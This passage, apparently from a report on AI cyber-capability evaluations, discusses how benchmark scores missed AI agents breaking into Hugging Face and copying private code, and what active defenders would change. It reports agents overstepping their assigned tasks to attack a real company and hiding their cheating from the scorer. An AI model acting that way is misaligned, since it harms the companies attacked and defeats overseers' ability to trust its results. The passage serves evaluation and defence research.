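The Hugging Face break-in most clearly shows the problem with relying on a single percentage. Similar tasks to those in ExploitGym led agents, some of them powered by Sol, to break into the company, yet Sol solved almost none of the hardest ExploitGym tasks when OpenAI later ran them with a decoy. That score accurately measured success on the assigned tasks, but it wrongly suggested that Sol could do little harm when given such tasks, because it did not cover what the agents did instead. Range results were a better guide, and OpenAI itself pointed to AISI's finding that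 Sol could sustain long attacks. But the research model that led the break-in had no public scores, so outsiders could not have anticipated it.

### What would active defenders change?

Most ranges have had no defenders, and the real incidents give some idea of what those tests miss. The espionage group's use of Claude was noisy, with thousands of requests at a rate no human could match, and Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped OpenAI's agents. These incidents are consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at evasion. Defenders would therefore probably make long attacks succeed much less often.

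Defenders would not stop every attack. The agents had a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems, which was long enough to copy private code. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it let the run continue. Defenders also have little chance to respond to an exploit that works within seconds of someone opening a web page. Against such exploits, Mozilla's approach of redesigning software to rule out a whole class of attack helps more than a fast response.

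Agents may also be noisy because they have had no reason to be quiet. OpenAI's agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer, the only observer that affected their result. A range with defenders who could end the run might show whether agents would hide from them too. Its designers would need to report how long each agent went unnoticed and how much it had reached by then, since an attack that defenders stop after two days can still be serious.
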